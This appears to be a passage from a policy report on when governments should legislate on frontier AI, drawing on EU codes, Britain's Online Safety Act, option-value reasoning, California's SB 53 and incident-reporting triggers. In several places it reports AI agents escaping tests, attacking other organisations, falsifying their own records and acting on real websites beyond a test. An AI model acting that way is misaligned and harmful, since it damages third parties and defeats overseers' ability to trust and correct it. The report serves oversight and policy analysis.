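The disinformation code worked better where companies released records that outsiders could examine. Before the 2019 European elections, the main platforms set up searchable libraries of political advertisements. Regulators who studied Facebook's advertisements noticed that the sponsor label disappeared when users shared an advertisement. In *Cracking the Code*, Colliver (2020) also found progress on political advertising but thought the code's self-regulatory design had fundamentally limited its effect.

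Commission officials likewise attributed the disinformation code's shortcomings mainly to self-regulation (EEAS's *Disinformation* (2020)). Jourová said it was time to "go beyond self-regulatory measures" (Telecompaper's *EU says self-regulation not enough to combat fake news online*). But the hate speech code was also self-regulatory, and it produced usable evidence because outsiders applied the same test to every company and kept the results. The disinformation code had no common performance indicators, the first shortcoming listed in Digital Watch's *EU Commission assesses effectiveness of Code of Practice on Disinformation*. Disinformation is also harder to test, since most false statements are legal and people disagree about which ones a platform should act on.

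The EU brought both codes under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to society. It added a revised hate speech code to the Act's framework in January 2025, according to the European Commission's *EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*. It added a stronger disinformation code, with common indicators, that July. Companies can still decline to sign, as they can with the EU's AI Code of Practice, but the legal duties apply to them anyway.

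The EU brought the hate speech code under the law even though it had produced good results. Jourová called it a "success story" in June 2020, when the Commission was already planning to use its results in drafting the Act (ALDE Party's *Commission's Code of Conduct to counter online hate speech brings results*). Some companies pulled back from the disinformation code as it gained legal weight. Twitter left in 2023, and in January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would drop the code's commitments on fact-checking. The banks that supplied LIBOR estimates had a similar incentive to leave once the law covered only participating banks.

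### What the Online Safety Act had achieved by late 2026

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It began enforcement in January 2025 with age checks on pornography sites (Ofcom, *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content*, 2025). In September 2026 it fined one provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer a legally binding information request (Ofcom, 2026). The site introduced the checks. Later that month Ofcom opened an investigation into Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, and in November it tightened its rules on child sexual abuse material (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

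These cases show that the Act has changed what some companies do, but not how much less harmful material children see, because fines and investigations measure the regulator's activity. In October, X (formerly Twitter) sent Ofcom its first quarterly report on how it handles complaints about suspected hate and terrorist content. These reports could become a useful data series, but X supplies the figures, so they will need the kind of outside check that the EU's testers provided.

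Enforcement is weakest against foreign sites. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) explains that it is hard to collect fines from sites with no assets in Britain. Ofcom can ask a court to disrupt a site's business or block it, but only while the site is still breaking the rules. A provider can therefore ignore its fine and avoid a court order by blocking British users. Griffiths also thinks the court process is too slow for emergencies, and suggests letting Ofcom order temporary action itself when there is an urgent risk of serious harm.

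Critics also object to the Act's effects on small sites, privacy and speech. Open Rights Group's *Online Harms white paper*, a response to the 2019 plans, pointed out that the plans covered nearly every online communication tool, including those of start-ups. Some volunteer-run forums closed as the duties took effect, because their organisers feared the paperwork and liability.

Age checks can also create records that hackers could steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. Critics also argue that platforms will remove lawful posts because the fines for leaving up illegal ones are so large. These objections count toward the cost of the law (*C*) in the earlier threshold rule. Children who use a virtual private network to appear to be abroad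 reduce the share of harm the law prevents (*r*).

### Lessons for frontier AI

Governments could quite easily copy the hate speech tests for AI. For a few weeks each year, outside testers could send the same dangerous requests to every company's public models and publish how many each model answered. The testers should use ordinary accounts, since companies may treat known testers better than the public. They would also have to change the requests each time, because companies could train their models to refuse the old ones. The new requests would need to be about as difficult as the old ones so that results could be compared from year to year.

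Such tests can't cover models that companies use only internally. For those, auditors could check the standard figures suggested earlier. These should be proportions where possible, because a raw count of alerts, like Facebook's count of fake accounts, could rise with either more misbehaviour or better detection.

An inquest like Molly Russell's may be a better way to investigate AI incidents. The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack worked within limits they had agreed with OpenAI, while a coroner can pursue any relevant evidence. An investigator with similar powers could learn much more from an incident that did limited damage, which matters most if the worst incidents would leave no chance to investigate and try again.

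Britain's timetable is a poor model for dangers of that kind. Online harms were frequent, so ministers could gather evidence as they occurred, and even a late law could protect children from later harms. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 2%, as assumed earlier, the chance of one during Britain's timetable of seven years and five months would be about 14%.

This is a stronger argument for a narrow law than for a hurried version of the Online Safety Act. Much of the dispute in Britain was about which kinds of speech to restrict across a vast number of websites, and a law on how a few dozen companies test and secure their models could avoid most of that dispute. But the law would need to provide faster emergency powers than Ofcom has. A court order that takes weeks can still be useful against a pornography site, but it would come too late to stop a developer about to publish the weights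 of a dangerous model.

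## Testing whether waiting produces learning

Governments that put off a frontier AI law often say they need to learn more first. This can be a good reason, because a law written later can draw on evidence that nobody has yet. But waiting doesn't produce evidence by itself, and a government that learns nothing in the meantime makes the same decision later, after losing some of the benefit of having the law sooner.

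### The option value of waiting

Economists worked out how to value waiting while studying the loss of wild land. The standard account is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Suppose a planner must decide whether to clear a forest for farming. The planner knows roughly what the crops will be worth but not what the forest is worth, since it may contain useful species that nobody has studied. If the planner leaves the forest standing, it can still be cleared next year, but clearing it is irreversible.

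In an example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a planner must decide whether to keep a forest before knowing if it is valuable or ordinary. Keeping it is worth 320 if it is valuable and 60 if it is ordinary, while clearing it after a wait is worth 140 either way. A planner who waits and learns which kind it is can get 320 or 140, while one who promises today to preserve it forever gets 320 or 60. The option value of waiting is the average improvement from choosing after learning.

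According to Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something during the delay and is still free to act on it.

In the forest example, the irreversible step is the clearing, so option value favours restraining the developer. Opponents of regulation sometimes cite option value as a reason for delay, because nobody can recover the money spent complying with a needless law. Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. In *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, Pindyck (2020) explains that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, which favours early action, while money spent on cutting emissions mostly cannot be recovered, which favours delay. He concludes that the net effect is ambiguous.

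Pindyck also warns that waiting may not reduce uncertainty. Uncertainty about how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet increased between the international climate assessments of 2007 and 2014, despite well-funded research.

Frontier AI, like climate change, involves both kinds of irreversibility, because companies can't recover compliance costs and nobody can recall published model weights. The theory therefore favours neither waiting nor acting in general, and the better choice depends on the numbers.

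### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that some danger from AI is real. A law would have a benefit of 80 if the danger is real and none if it isn't, and would impose a burden of 10 either way. The government can legislate now or decide in a year, but waiting would reduce the benefit from 80 to 60.

If the government legislates now, the expected result is

0.3 × 80 − 10 = 14

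If it waits and learns the truth, it legislates only when the danger is real, and gains 60 − 10 = 50 in those cases:

0.3 × 50 = 15

If it waits and learns nothing, the chance of danger is still 30%. The law is still worth passing, but is worth less than before:

0.3 × 60 − 10 = 8

Real evidence usually falls between these extremes. Suppose that after a year the government gets a signal that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the chance of a false alarm is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The government therefore legislates 38% of the time, and the law does some good in 24% of cases:

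0.24 × 60 − 0.38 × 10 = 10.6

After an all-clear signal, the chance of danger falls to about 10%. A law would then have an average benefit of about 6 and a cost of 10, so the government is right not to pass it.

| Choice | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Legislate now | 14 |
| Wait a year and learn the truth | 15 |
| Wait a year for a signal that is right 80% of the time | 10.6 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 8 |

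Even if waiting produced perfect information, it would beat immediate action by only 1. Waiting would avoid a needless law, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, but the delay would lose 0.3 × 20 = 6. An imperfect signal would have to be right more than 95% of the time for waiting to be better, and it is hard to think of a test of AI safety that reliable.

Waiting is a better option when the danger is less likely. If the chance were 10%, legislating now would lose 2 on average, while waiting for the same 80% signal would gain 2.2. A government that thinks the danger unlikely can therefore be right to wait, but it gains from waiting only if it collects the signal, because without one it would never have a reason to legislate.

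The example so far treats the law as permanent. Suppose instead that half its cost comes after the first year, and that the government can repeal it. If the government legislates now and then learns the truth, it keeps the law when the danger is real and repeals it, having spent only 5, when it isn't:

0.3 × 70 − 0.7 × 5 = 17.5

This is better than any form of waiting in the table. The advantage is larger if the law produces the information, because a government that waits may never learn the truth.

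### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why delay usually makes a technology harder to control. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary of the problem: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this happens because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct control.

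Collingridge's argument makes a long wait much harder to justify. If each further year of waiting removes a quarter of the remaining benefit, perfect information that takes two years to arrive yields 0.3 × (45 − 10) = 10.5. If it takes three years, it yields only about 7. More than three years passed between the White House commitments of July 2023 and December 2026.

The dilemma describes a tendency that governments have sometimes overcome. The EU and the United States tightened their chemicals laws long after the industry was established. AI may be easier to change than chemicals, because developers replace their models within months and a new rule can apply to the next generation. But customers and investors come to depend on the companies themselves.

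Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. That favours a light law that the legislature can repeal over both a heavy law and a delay that lets a technology become too entrenched to control.

### What governments needed in order to learn

To learn from a delay, a government needs access to the companies, data it can compare across companies and years, someone whose job is to analyse it, and a decision that the results could change. Between 2023 and 2026, governments did fairly well on analysis but badly on comparable data. In several governments, evidence also seemed unable to change the decision.

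Access has improved, but AISI, CAISI and METR still need the companies' permission, and the European Commission has been able to demand documents only since August 2026. California tried to create another source of information by protecting whistleblowers in SB 53. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

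Comparable data are scarcer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure AI's contribution to their research in different ways, so legislators can't tell which company is moving faster. Researchers have scored compliance with the White House commitments only once, so nobody knows whether compliance has since risen or fallen. AISI's simulated cyberattacks are an exception, because AISI can run the same attack on successive models.

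Governments have hired capable analysts at AISI and CAISI, but their findings don't always reach the people who need them. For example, the White House's secrecy about its testing framework made it harder for Congress to learn from the tests.

The most serious problem in London and Washington has been governments' limited freedom to change course. British ministers postponed their bill because of trade and parliamentary timing, and Trump's opposition would block most federal bills whatever CAISI found. In the worked example, a government that wouldn't legislate even after an alarm gets no option value from waiting, however good its research is.

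California fit the theory more closely. In the year between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53, a named group of experts did the analysis, and a decision was put off until the result was in. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments based on the group's report.

### The argument for disclosure first

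*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) explains why a company worried about catastrophe might still have wanted to delay strict rules. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or escape human control, but not what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might therefore have created pointless paperwork while missing the most important dangers.

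Anthropic concluded that developers should first have to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Legislators could then use this evidence to write rules targeting the worst risks. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here". He called for regulation like that for aircraft, with compulsory testing and audits, and a power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models.

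This is an option value argument, and Amodei describes Anthropic's early proposals as ways to "preserve optionality". It also passes an important test, because he changed his position when he thought the evidence had changed. His fear of badly aimed laws was reasonable, since the EU settled its main rules in 2023 and they fit poorly with the models that caused the worst incidents of 2026 while still in testing.

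However, the learning did not happen quite as planned. Amodei's leading example of new evidence is Mythos Preview, a model whose abilities Anthropic discovered in its own testing. When he wrote, SB 53 had been in force for about five months and New York's disclosure law had not yet taken effect. Disclosure laws can therefore hardly have produced most of the evidence that persuaded him to go beyond them.

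California waited until 2025 and still repeated the EU's mistake, since SB 53 also failed to cover the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei himself worries that recent government action is at least a year behind the technology. His argument is a much better reason to start with disclosure than to wait as long as most governments did to require it.

### What California learned from SB 53

SB 53 was supposed to let legislators learn by regulating. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and acting too late may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by letting companies design their own safeguards, making them disclose the evidence, and letting public bodies check it. Scott Singer, the lead writer of *Trust but Verify*, also helped write the *California Report*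 that proposed this approach, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

One early result is that outsiders can use published promises to look for breaches. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and that the Midas Project said the company had not done so. Before SB 53, this omission would have been at most a broken promise. It may now break the law, but the Midas Project's claim is only an accusation, and enforcement is up to the state.

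The law is much weaker at revealing what happens inside companies. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) warned before the law took effect that it had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Hugging Face attack supported this warning. OpenAI disclosed its role without any legal duty to do so, and the attorney general subpoenaed the company afterwards (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

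Even when a company reports an incident, the state may not have enough evidence. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the California, New York and Illinois laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. These omissions look more serious after the Hugging Face attack, in which AI agents falsified parts of some of their own records.

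OpenAI responded by asking California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing. It said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). That statement is useful evidence about the cost of a stricter law, although OpenAI has an interest in making its safeguards sound expensive.

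OpenAI's suggested definition is also narrow. According to Constantin, developers would monitor only for incidents in which a model could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The takeover of the German wiki might not count if OpenAI's agents obtained nothing confidential there.

California has begun to respond to these problems. In August it passed two laws on AI auditors, which *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises. SB 813 creates a class of state-credentialed auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, within about two months, whether to require independent verification, auditors inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting.

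That is a fairly quick response to an attack that OpenAI had disclosed in July. British ministers and members of Congress heard the same news, but they had no frontier AI statute to compare it with. Because California had already defined a reportable incident, its officials had to say whether this one qualified, and legislators learned from the answer which part of the law to fix.

In SB 53's first year, California seems to have learned more about the law's defects than about the dangers of AI. Carnegie's report still treats basic matters as undecided, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Some companies may have sent the state useful information that it hasn't published, so this judgment could change.

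### Where the evidence came from

| What people learned, 2023–2026 | Who found it | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading models can exploit serious software flaws | Anthropic, AISI and Epoch AI | Research, partly with voluntary access |
| Mid-2025 models gave novices little measurable help in a biology laboratory | Hong and colleagues | Research |
| Agents can escape from tests and attack other companies | Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside researchers | An accident, followed by voluntary disclosure |
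| Companies weaken pledges to pause | Future of Life Institute | Watching promises over time |
| Some developers ignored EU duties while there were no penalties | European Commission | Legal duties |
| California's definition of an incident is too narrow | State officials and outside lawyers | Legal duties, tested by an accident |

Only the finding about pledges clearly required a period of voluntary commitments, because it takes time to see whether promises last. Even so, governments could have required disclosure while observing the same promises.

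Most of the research would probably have happened with or without a law. Governments that waited can still use it before committing to anything, but a government that already had a light law could use the same research to improve it, as California is doing.

The findings that came from legal duties are the hardest for a waiting government to produce itself. Britain, Canada and Australia can easily learn from California and the EU, which is an advantage of acting later. But this depends on another government going first, and Canadian ministers can't learn from foreign experience how many developers would comply with a Canadian law.

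### When demanding evidence prevents its collection

The central argument of Casper and colleagues is that some evidence will not appear unless a government requires it. They think a poor understanding of AI's risks is a reason to pass certain kinds of regulation now. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Uncertainty about the risks may justify postponing substantive rules, but process rules can reduce that uncertainty.

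Casper and colleagues give several reasons not to treat the existing evidence as a fair sample. Companies choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Harms that are easy to measure get more study than subtle ones. Unprecedented failures leave no record until they happen, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

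Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Lawyers commonly advise them not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If no law requires a developer to record a risk, leaving it unrecorded may be the safest legal course, much as the old American chemicals law discouraged testing. Waiting would not produce this evidence, because developers would never write it down.

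Demands for evidence can become a delaying tactic, as they did with tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues set these statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

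The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that the members of Congress were wrong. Honest and dishonest sceptics often use the same words, and sometimes the evidence really is too weak. A better way to tell them apart is by whether they support measures that would produce the evidence they say is missing.

By that standard, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others for its vague proposals and for not disclosing that five of the 17 had industry ties. But that article asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and in 2025 Bommasani and colleagues recommended disclosure in their advice to California.

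Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation that seeks evidence. Sorting them by what each contributes to learning reveals an imbalance:

| What learning needs | Proposed goals |
| --- | --- |
| Access | Independent risk assessments; publication of documents, with full versions for regulators; whistleblower protection |
| Comparable data | Registration of models; basic facts about each model; internal risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures; labels on AI-generated content; incident reports |
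| Analysis | Government AI institutes |
| A decision that can change | Letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |

Ten of the programme's 15 measures would produce data, and only one would provide a public body to analyse it. The programme is a good way to gather missing evidence, but it would do little about a government that ignores the evidence it has, because none of the measures would oblige a legislature to reconsider anything.

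In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the EU fully met nine of the goals and that Britain met one, by having a government institute. In November 2026, MPs listed several of the goals Britain had not met, including independent assessments and incident reports, as remaining gaps. If British ministers were waiting in order to learn, they did not use most of the available ways to do so.

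### How early rules can preserve bad methods

Critics of early regulation can reply that process rules can also be wrong, and that a legislature may be stuck with them. For instance, a law passed in 2024 might have required developers to report scores on written biology tests, which the trial by Hong and colleagues later cast doubt on. Developers would still be paying for the tests, and officials might still trust them.

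The Collingridge dilemma can apply to laws as well as technologies, because a law can be hard to change by the time its flaws are clear. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is an example. It missed the most important AI incident of 2026, but New York and Illinois use the same definition, and companies build their reporting systems around such definitions and may resist changing them.

This is a good objection to writing particular tests or narrow definitions into a statute, but a weaker one to disclosure in general, because a state with no law would not have received a report on the attack either. A faulty rule does more harm than no rule mainly when it costs a lot, reassures people wrongly or takes the place of a better one. Duties to keep records and show them to investigators are also less likely to go out of date than a required test, since investigators can use old records to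 answer new questions.

Casper and colleagues consider a related worry, that information from process rules will lead to stricter regulation. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that evidence is meant to do so. That is fair, but it assumes policymakers will interpret the evidence sensibly. A developer that reports 50 minor incidents could seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look for incidents.

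The harm a bad definition does depends largely on how quickly someone can correct it. FPF's *California’s SB 53* notes that legislators removed the attorney general's power to make rules under the law and instead asked the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes. Correcting the definition of an incident will therefore probably take another bill. Moses observes that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that a faster change generally needs a two-thirds vote, a budget measure or emergency powers.

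## Writing the trigger down in advance

Nobody can show that a minister has broken a promise to legislate "if necessary" unless the minister said beforehand which finding would lead to which law. Britain tried to do this with its 2024 checklist, and the EU with its threat to regulate disinformation, but neither specified what result would be bad enough to lead to a law. American officials sometimes state no condition at all. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

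### The parts of a trigger

A usable trigger has five parts:

- an *indicator*, which is the thing to measure
- a *threshold*, the value at which the government acts
- a named body that does the measuring
- a date by which that body must publish the result
- a *default*, meaning what happens if nobody acts

Politicians tend to leave out the date and the default, which are the parts that constrain them most. Without a date, a government can always wait for one more study. The default determines which side has to win a vote. Opponents of a law only have to stall if nothing happens automatically, but they need a majority to stop a law that takes effect unless someone blocks it.

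### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on safety policies for AI companies, explained a similar idea, the if-then commitment, in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a particular dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those protections aren't ready.

In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model that could guide a malicious person to a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10% for someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer could then release the model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting such advice, and would have to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal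 it. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

Such a commitment appeals to a divided legislature because people can accept it without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive. Those who expect the danger next year expect the protections to start then, while those who think it will never come expect to pay for little more than testing.

The "if" is hard to measure. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build a real weapon, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as biology questions. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may not be dangerous either. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, with protections starting when tests suggest that the capability is near.

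Anthropic found that the uncertain zone was much wider than it had expected. In May 2025 it activated stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Karnofsky, who by then worked there, wrote nine months later in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought he had been wrong to imagine a single "risk line". Anthropic (2026) adds that laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

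Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the capabilities that would have required a pause. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. This is a good reason to choose the "then" half of a commitment carefully, because a severe consequence gives people a motive to misjudge whether the "if" has been met.

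A company can test its own model and hold it back, but a government depends on developers for evidence and on a legislature to pass the law. To adapt the design, a government therefore needs the power to collect evidence from the beginning. It also has to enact the consequence in advance, because ministers can't promise how a future parliament will vote.

The written trigger should also specify how to treat ambiguous results. An ambiguous result should probably count as reaching the threshold for a light duty such as incident reporting, but it should not count for a licence, which needs much stronger evidence.

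Karnofsky would let companies include an escape clause in case a less careful rival is about to overtake them. A government could include one for a burdensome duty, such as a limit on development. A reporting duty doesn't need one, because reporting an incident hardly slows a developer down.

### Five legal devices

| Device | Real example | Ever used? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve power | UK Pension Schemes Act 2026 | No, and ministers can't use it before 2028 |
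| Commencement by order | Section 40 of the UK Crime and Courts Act 2013 | Never, and Parliament repealed it in 2024 |
| Expiry clause | US chemical security programme | Yes, the programme lapsed in 2023 |
| Mandatory review | Yearly reports under California's SB 53 | Not yet |
| Industry code with a binding fallback | Australia's Online Safety Act | Yes, for two of eight codes in 2023 |

British pension providers have promised, in the voluntary Mansion House Accord, to invest more of their savers' money in assets such as private companies. Under the new pensions act, ministers can compel them to do so if the ministers judge the voluntary results insufficient, according to the trade publication IPE. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that ministers can demand no more than the accord's targets of 10% of a fund, including 5% in British assets. The power expires in 2032 if ministers haven't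 used it. Mondaq's *Mandation and pension scheme investment* points out that if the pledge succeeds, the power should lapse. A reserve power can therefore work without being used, but this one lacks a clear threshold because ministers decide what "insufficient" means.

Commencement by order leaves even more to ministers. Section 40 would have made publishers outside an approved press regulator pay the costs of certain lawsuits even when they won, as SCL's *Media Bill receives Royal Assent* explains. Parliament passed it in 2013, but no minister brought it into force. The government repealed it, arguing in the *Media Bill supporting documents* that it could have "a chilling effect on the freedom of the press". That may well have been right, but successive ministers had avoided a decision for 11 years after Parliament voted for the measure.

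Expiry clauses have the opposite problem, since they can end a law that almost everyone wants. The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme made high-risk chemical plants protect themselves against terrorists. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but a senator's objection or another procedural obstacle can stop a bill just before a recess. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that on 26 July the Senate blocked a motion to consider the extension. The programme expired two days later, although nobody had found it unnecessary. CISA's *Industry Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Resources* confirms that the agency could no longer inspect plants or enforce their security plans.

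A mandatory review requires officials to look at the evidence but doesn't require anyone to act on it. California's emergency services office must send the governor and legislature a yearly anonymised summary of AI incidents, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The first summary is due in 2027, too late to help with the Hugging Face attack, so Newsom had to order a separate review.

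Australia's arrangement has the best record of the five. In April 2022 its online safety regulator, eSafety, formally asked industry associations to write codes on illegal material such as child abuse images. The law let eSafety register a code, which made it binding, or write a standard itself if the code lacked "appropriate community safeguards". eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes* reports that the regulator registered five of the eight codes in mid-2023 and rejected two, which it replaced with its own standards. It delayed registering the last, for search engines, until the industry had dealt with generative AI. The process took less than 14 months from the request to the rejections. However, eSafety assessed only what the codes said, and a government worried about broken AI commitments would also have to assess what companies do.

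These devices should appeal to people who are wary of early regulation. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid overregulating now while building the capacity to regulate well later. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* compares regulation to a financial option, since regulators can act now or "hold their authority in reserve". But a regulator can hold authority in reserve only if a legislature has already granted it, so AEI's comparison supports passing a dormant law more than it supports passing nothing.

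### A worked trigger for incident reporting

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no US federal law aimed specifically at disclosure by frontier developers. A White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it began designing a disclosure process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Britain has only asked for reports. Either government could enact a dormant duty like the one below, in which every number and date is illustrative.

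| Part | To start the duty | To relax the duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator | Serious incidents in the past 12 months that someone else revealed and the developer had not reported within 72 hours of their start | Share of reports in the past 24 months that told the government something it didn't already know |
| Threshold | Two | Below 10%, from at least 20 reports |
| Who measures | National cybersecurity agency | State auditor |
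| Date | 30 June 2027, then every six months | Three years after the duty starts, then every two years |
| Default | The duty starts 90 days later unless the legislature votes to stop it | Developers send quarterly summaries instead, unless the legislature votes to keep full reports |

A serious incident would be an observable event, such as an AI agent breaking into another organisation's computers, a model getting around its developer's controls, or a thief copying unreleased weights. LawAI recommends categories like these for California, whether or not anyone is harmed, because they leave less to the developer's judgment.

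Once the duty starts, developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York's law. They would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and keep the evidence for five years, as LawAI suggests.

The count includes only incidents that someone other than the developer revealed, because penalizing companies for disclosing their own incidents would encourage them to keep quiet. In October, for instance, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer reports that Anthropic itself told the government, so the episode would not count.

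The threshold is low because outsiders will miss many incidents. Suppose they reveal one in five of the incidents that developers fail to report. If developers fail to report two incidents in a year, the chance that outsiders reveal both and the count reaches the threshold of two is 4%. With ten unreported incidents, the chance of reaching the threshold is about 62%, and with 20 it is about 93%. The trigger would therefore seldom fire over an isolated lapse, but it would probably catch widespread failure to report within a year or two.

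This trigger would have been met in 2026, because outsiders revealed both the Hugging Face break-in and the attack on RubyGems. Herbosch notes that agents flooded the RubyGems registry with hundreds of packages. This doesn't show that two is the right threshold, since anyone can choose a number that past events already meet. But a government that finds these terms reasonable has little reason to wait another year.

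The condition for relaxing the duty uses a different indicator, a long run of reports from which officials learn nothing new. That would show that the duty adds little. If outsiders merely stopped finding unreported incidents, the duty might be working, and dropping it could bring the problem back. If the auditor found twice in a row that the reports added nothing new, the duty would end unless the legislature voted to keep it. Because those findings have to come first, the duty couldn't lapse just because the legislature was too busy to vote. If the auditor missed its deadline, the duty would continue but fines would stop until the auditor reported, which gives the government a reason to get the review done.

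A duty should also give way to an equivalent one elsewhere. SB 53 (text at Counsel Stack) lets California's emergency services office accept a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter, even if the reports don't go to California. Another government copying this clause should require that it also receive the reports, or it would lose the information the duty was meant to provide.

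### How triggers fail

Governments often set thresholds on what is easy to count, such as computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that they use computing power because they tend to learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or released it. But LawAI points out that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm whether the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack exceeded California's threshold. It adds that smaller models will probably soon match today's best. The remedy is to use computing power to identify developers and then cover all their models.

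That still leaves out danger from people who aren't frontier developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June, University of Toronto researchers showed that openly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Taking reports from victims, regardless of who built the model, would help officials notice such attacks.

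Companies can also influence how the trigger is measured. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework because CAISI would develop missing evaluation methods with the companies it would evaluate. Officials need the companies' technical advice, but they can still choose the tests themselves, keep some of them secret, and publish what each company asked them to change.

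Sometimes only the companies have the evidence, so the government's power to demand records should apply from the first day, whether or not the trigger has been met. Otherwise the government would need evidence before it could collect any, which was the mistake of the 1976 chemicals law. Whistleblowers can help too, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's protections cover only employees with contracts under Californian law, and that only some of those employees can safely report a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule.

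Thresholds also tend to move as models approach them. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Williams and Freund record that in February 2026 the company replaced this threshold and a higher one with a single threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The change may have had good scientific reasons, but it removed the earlier warning point. A government can also delay a trigger by never finishing its definition. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the Institute for Security and Technology found that the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

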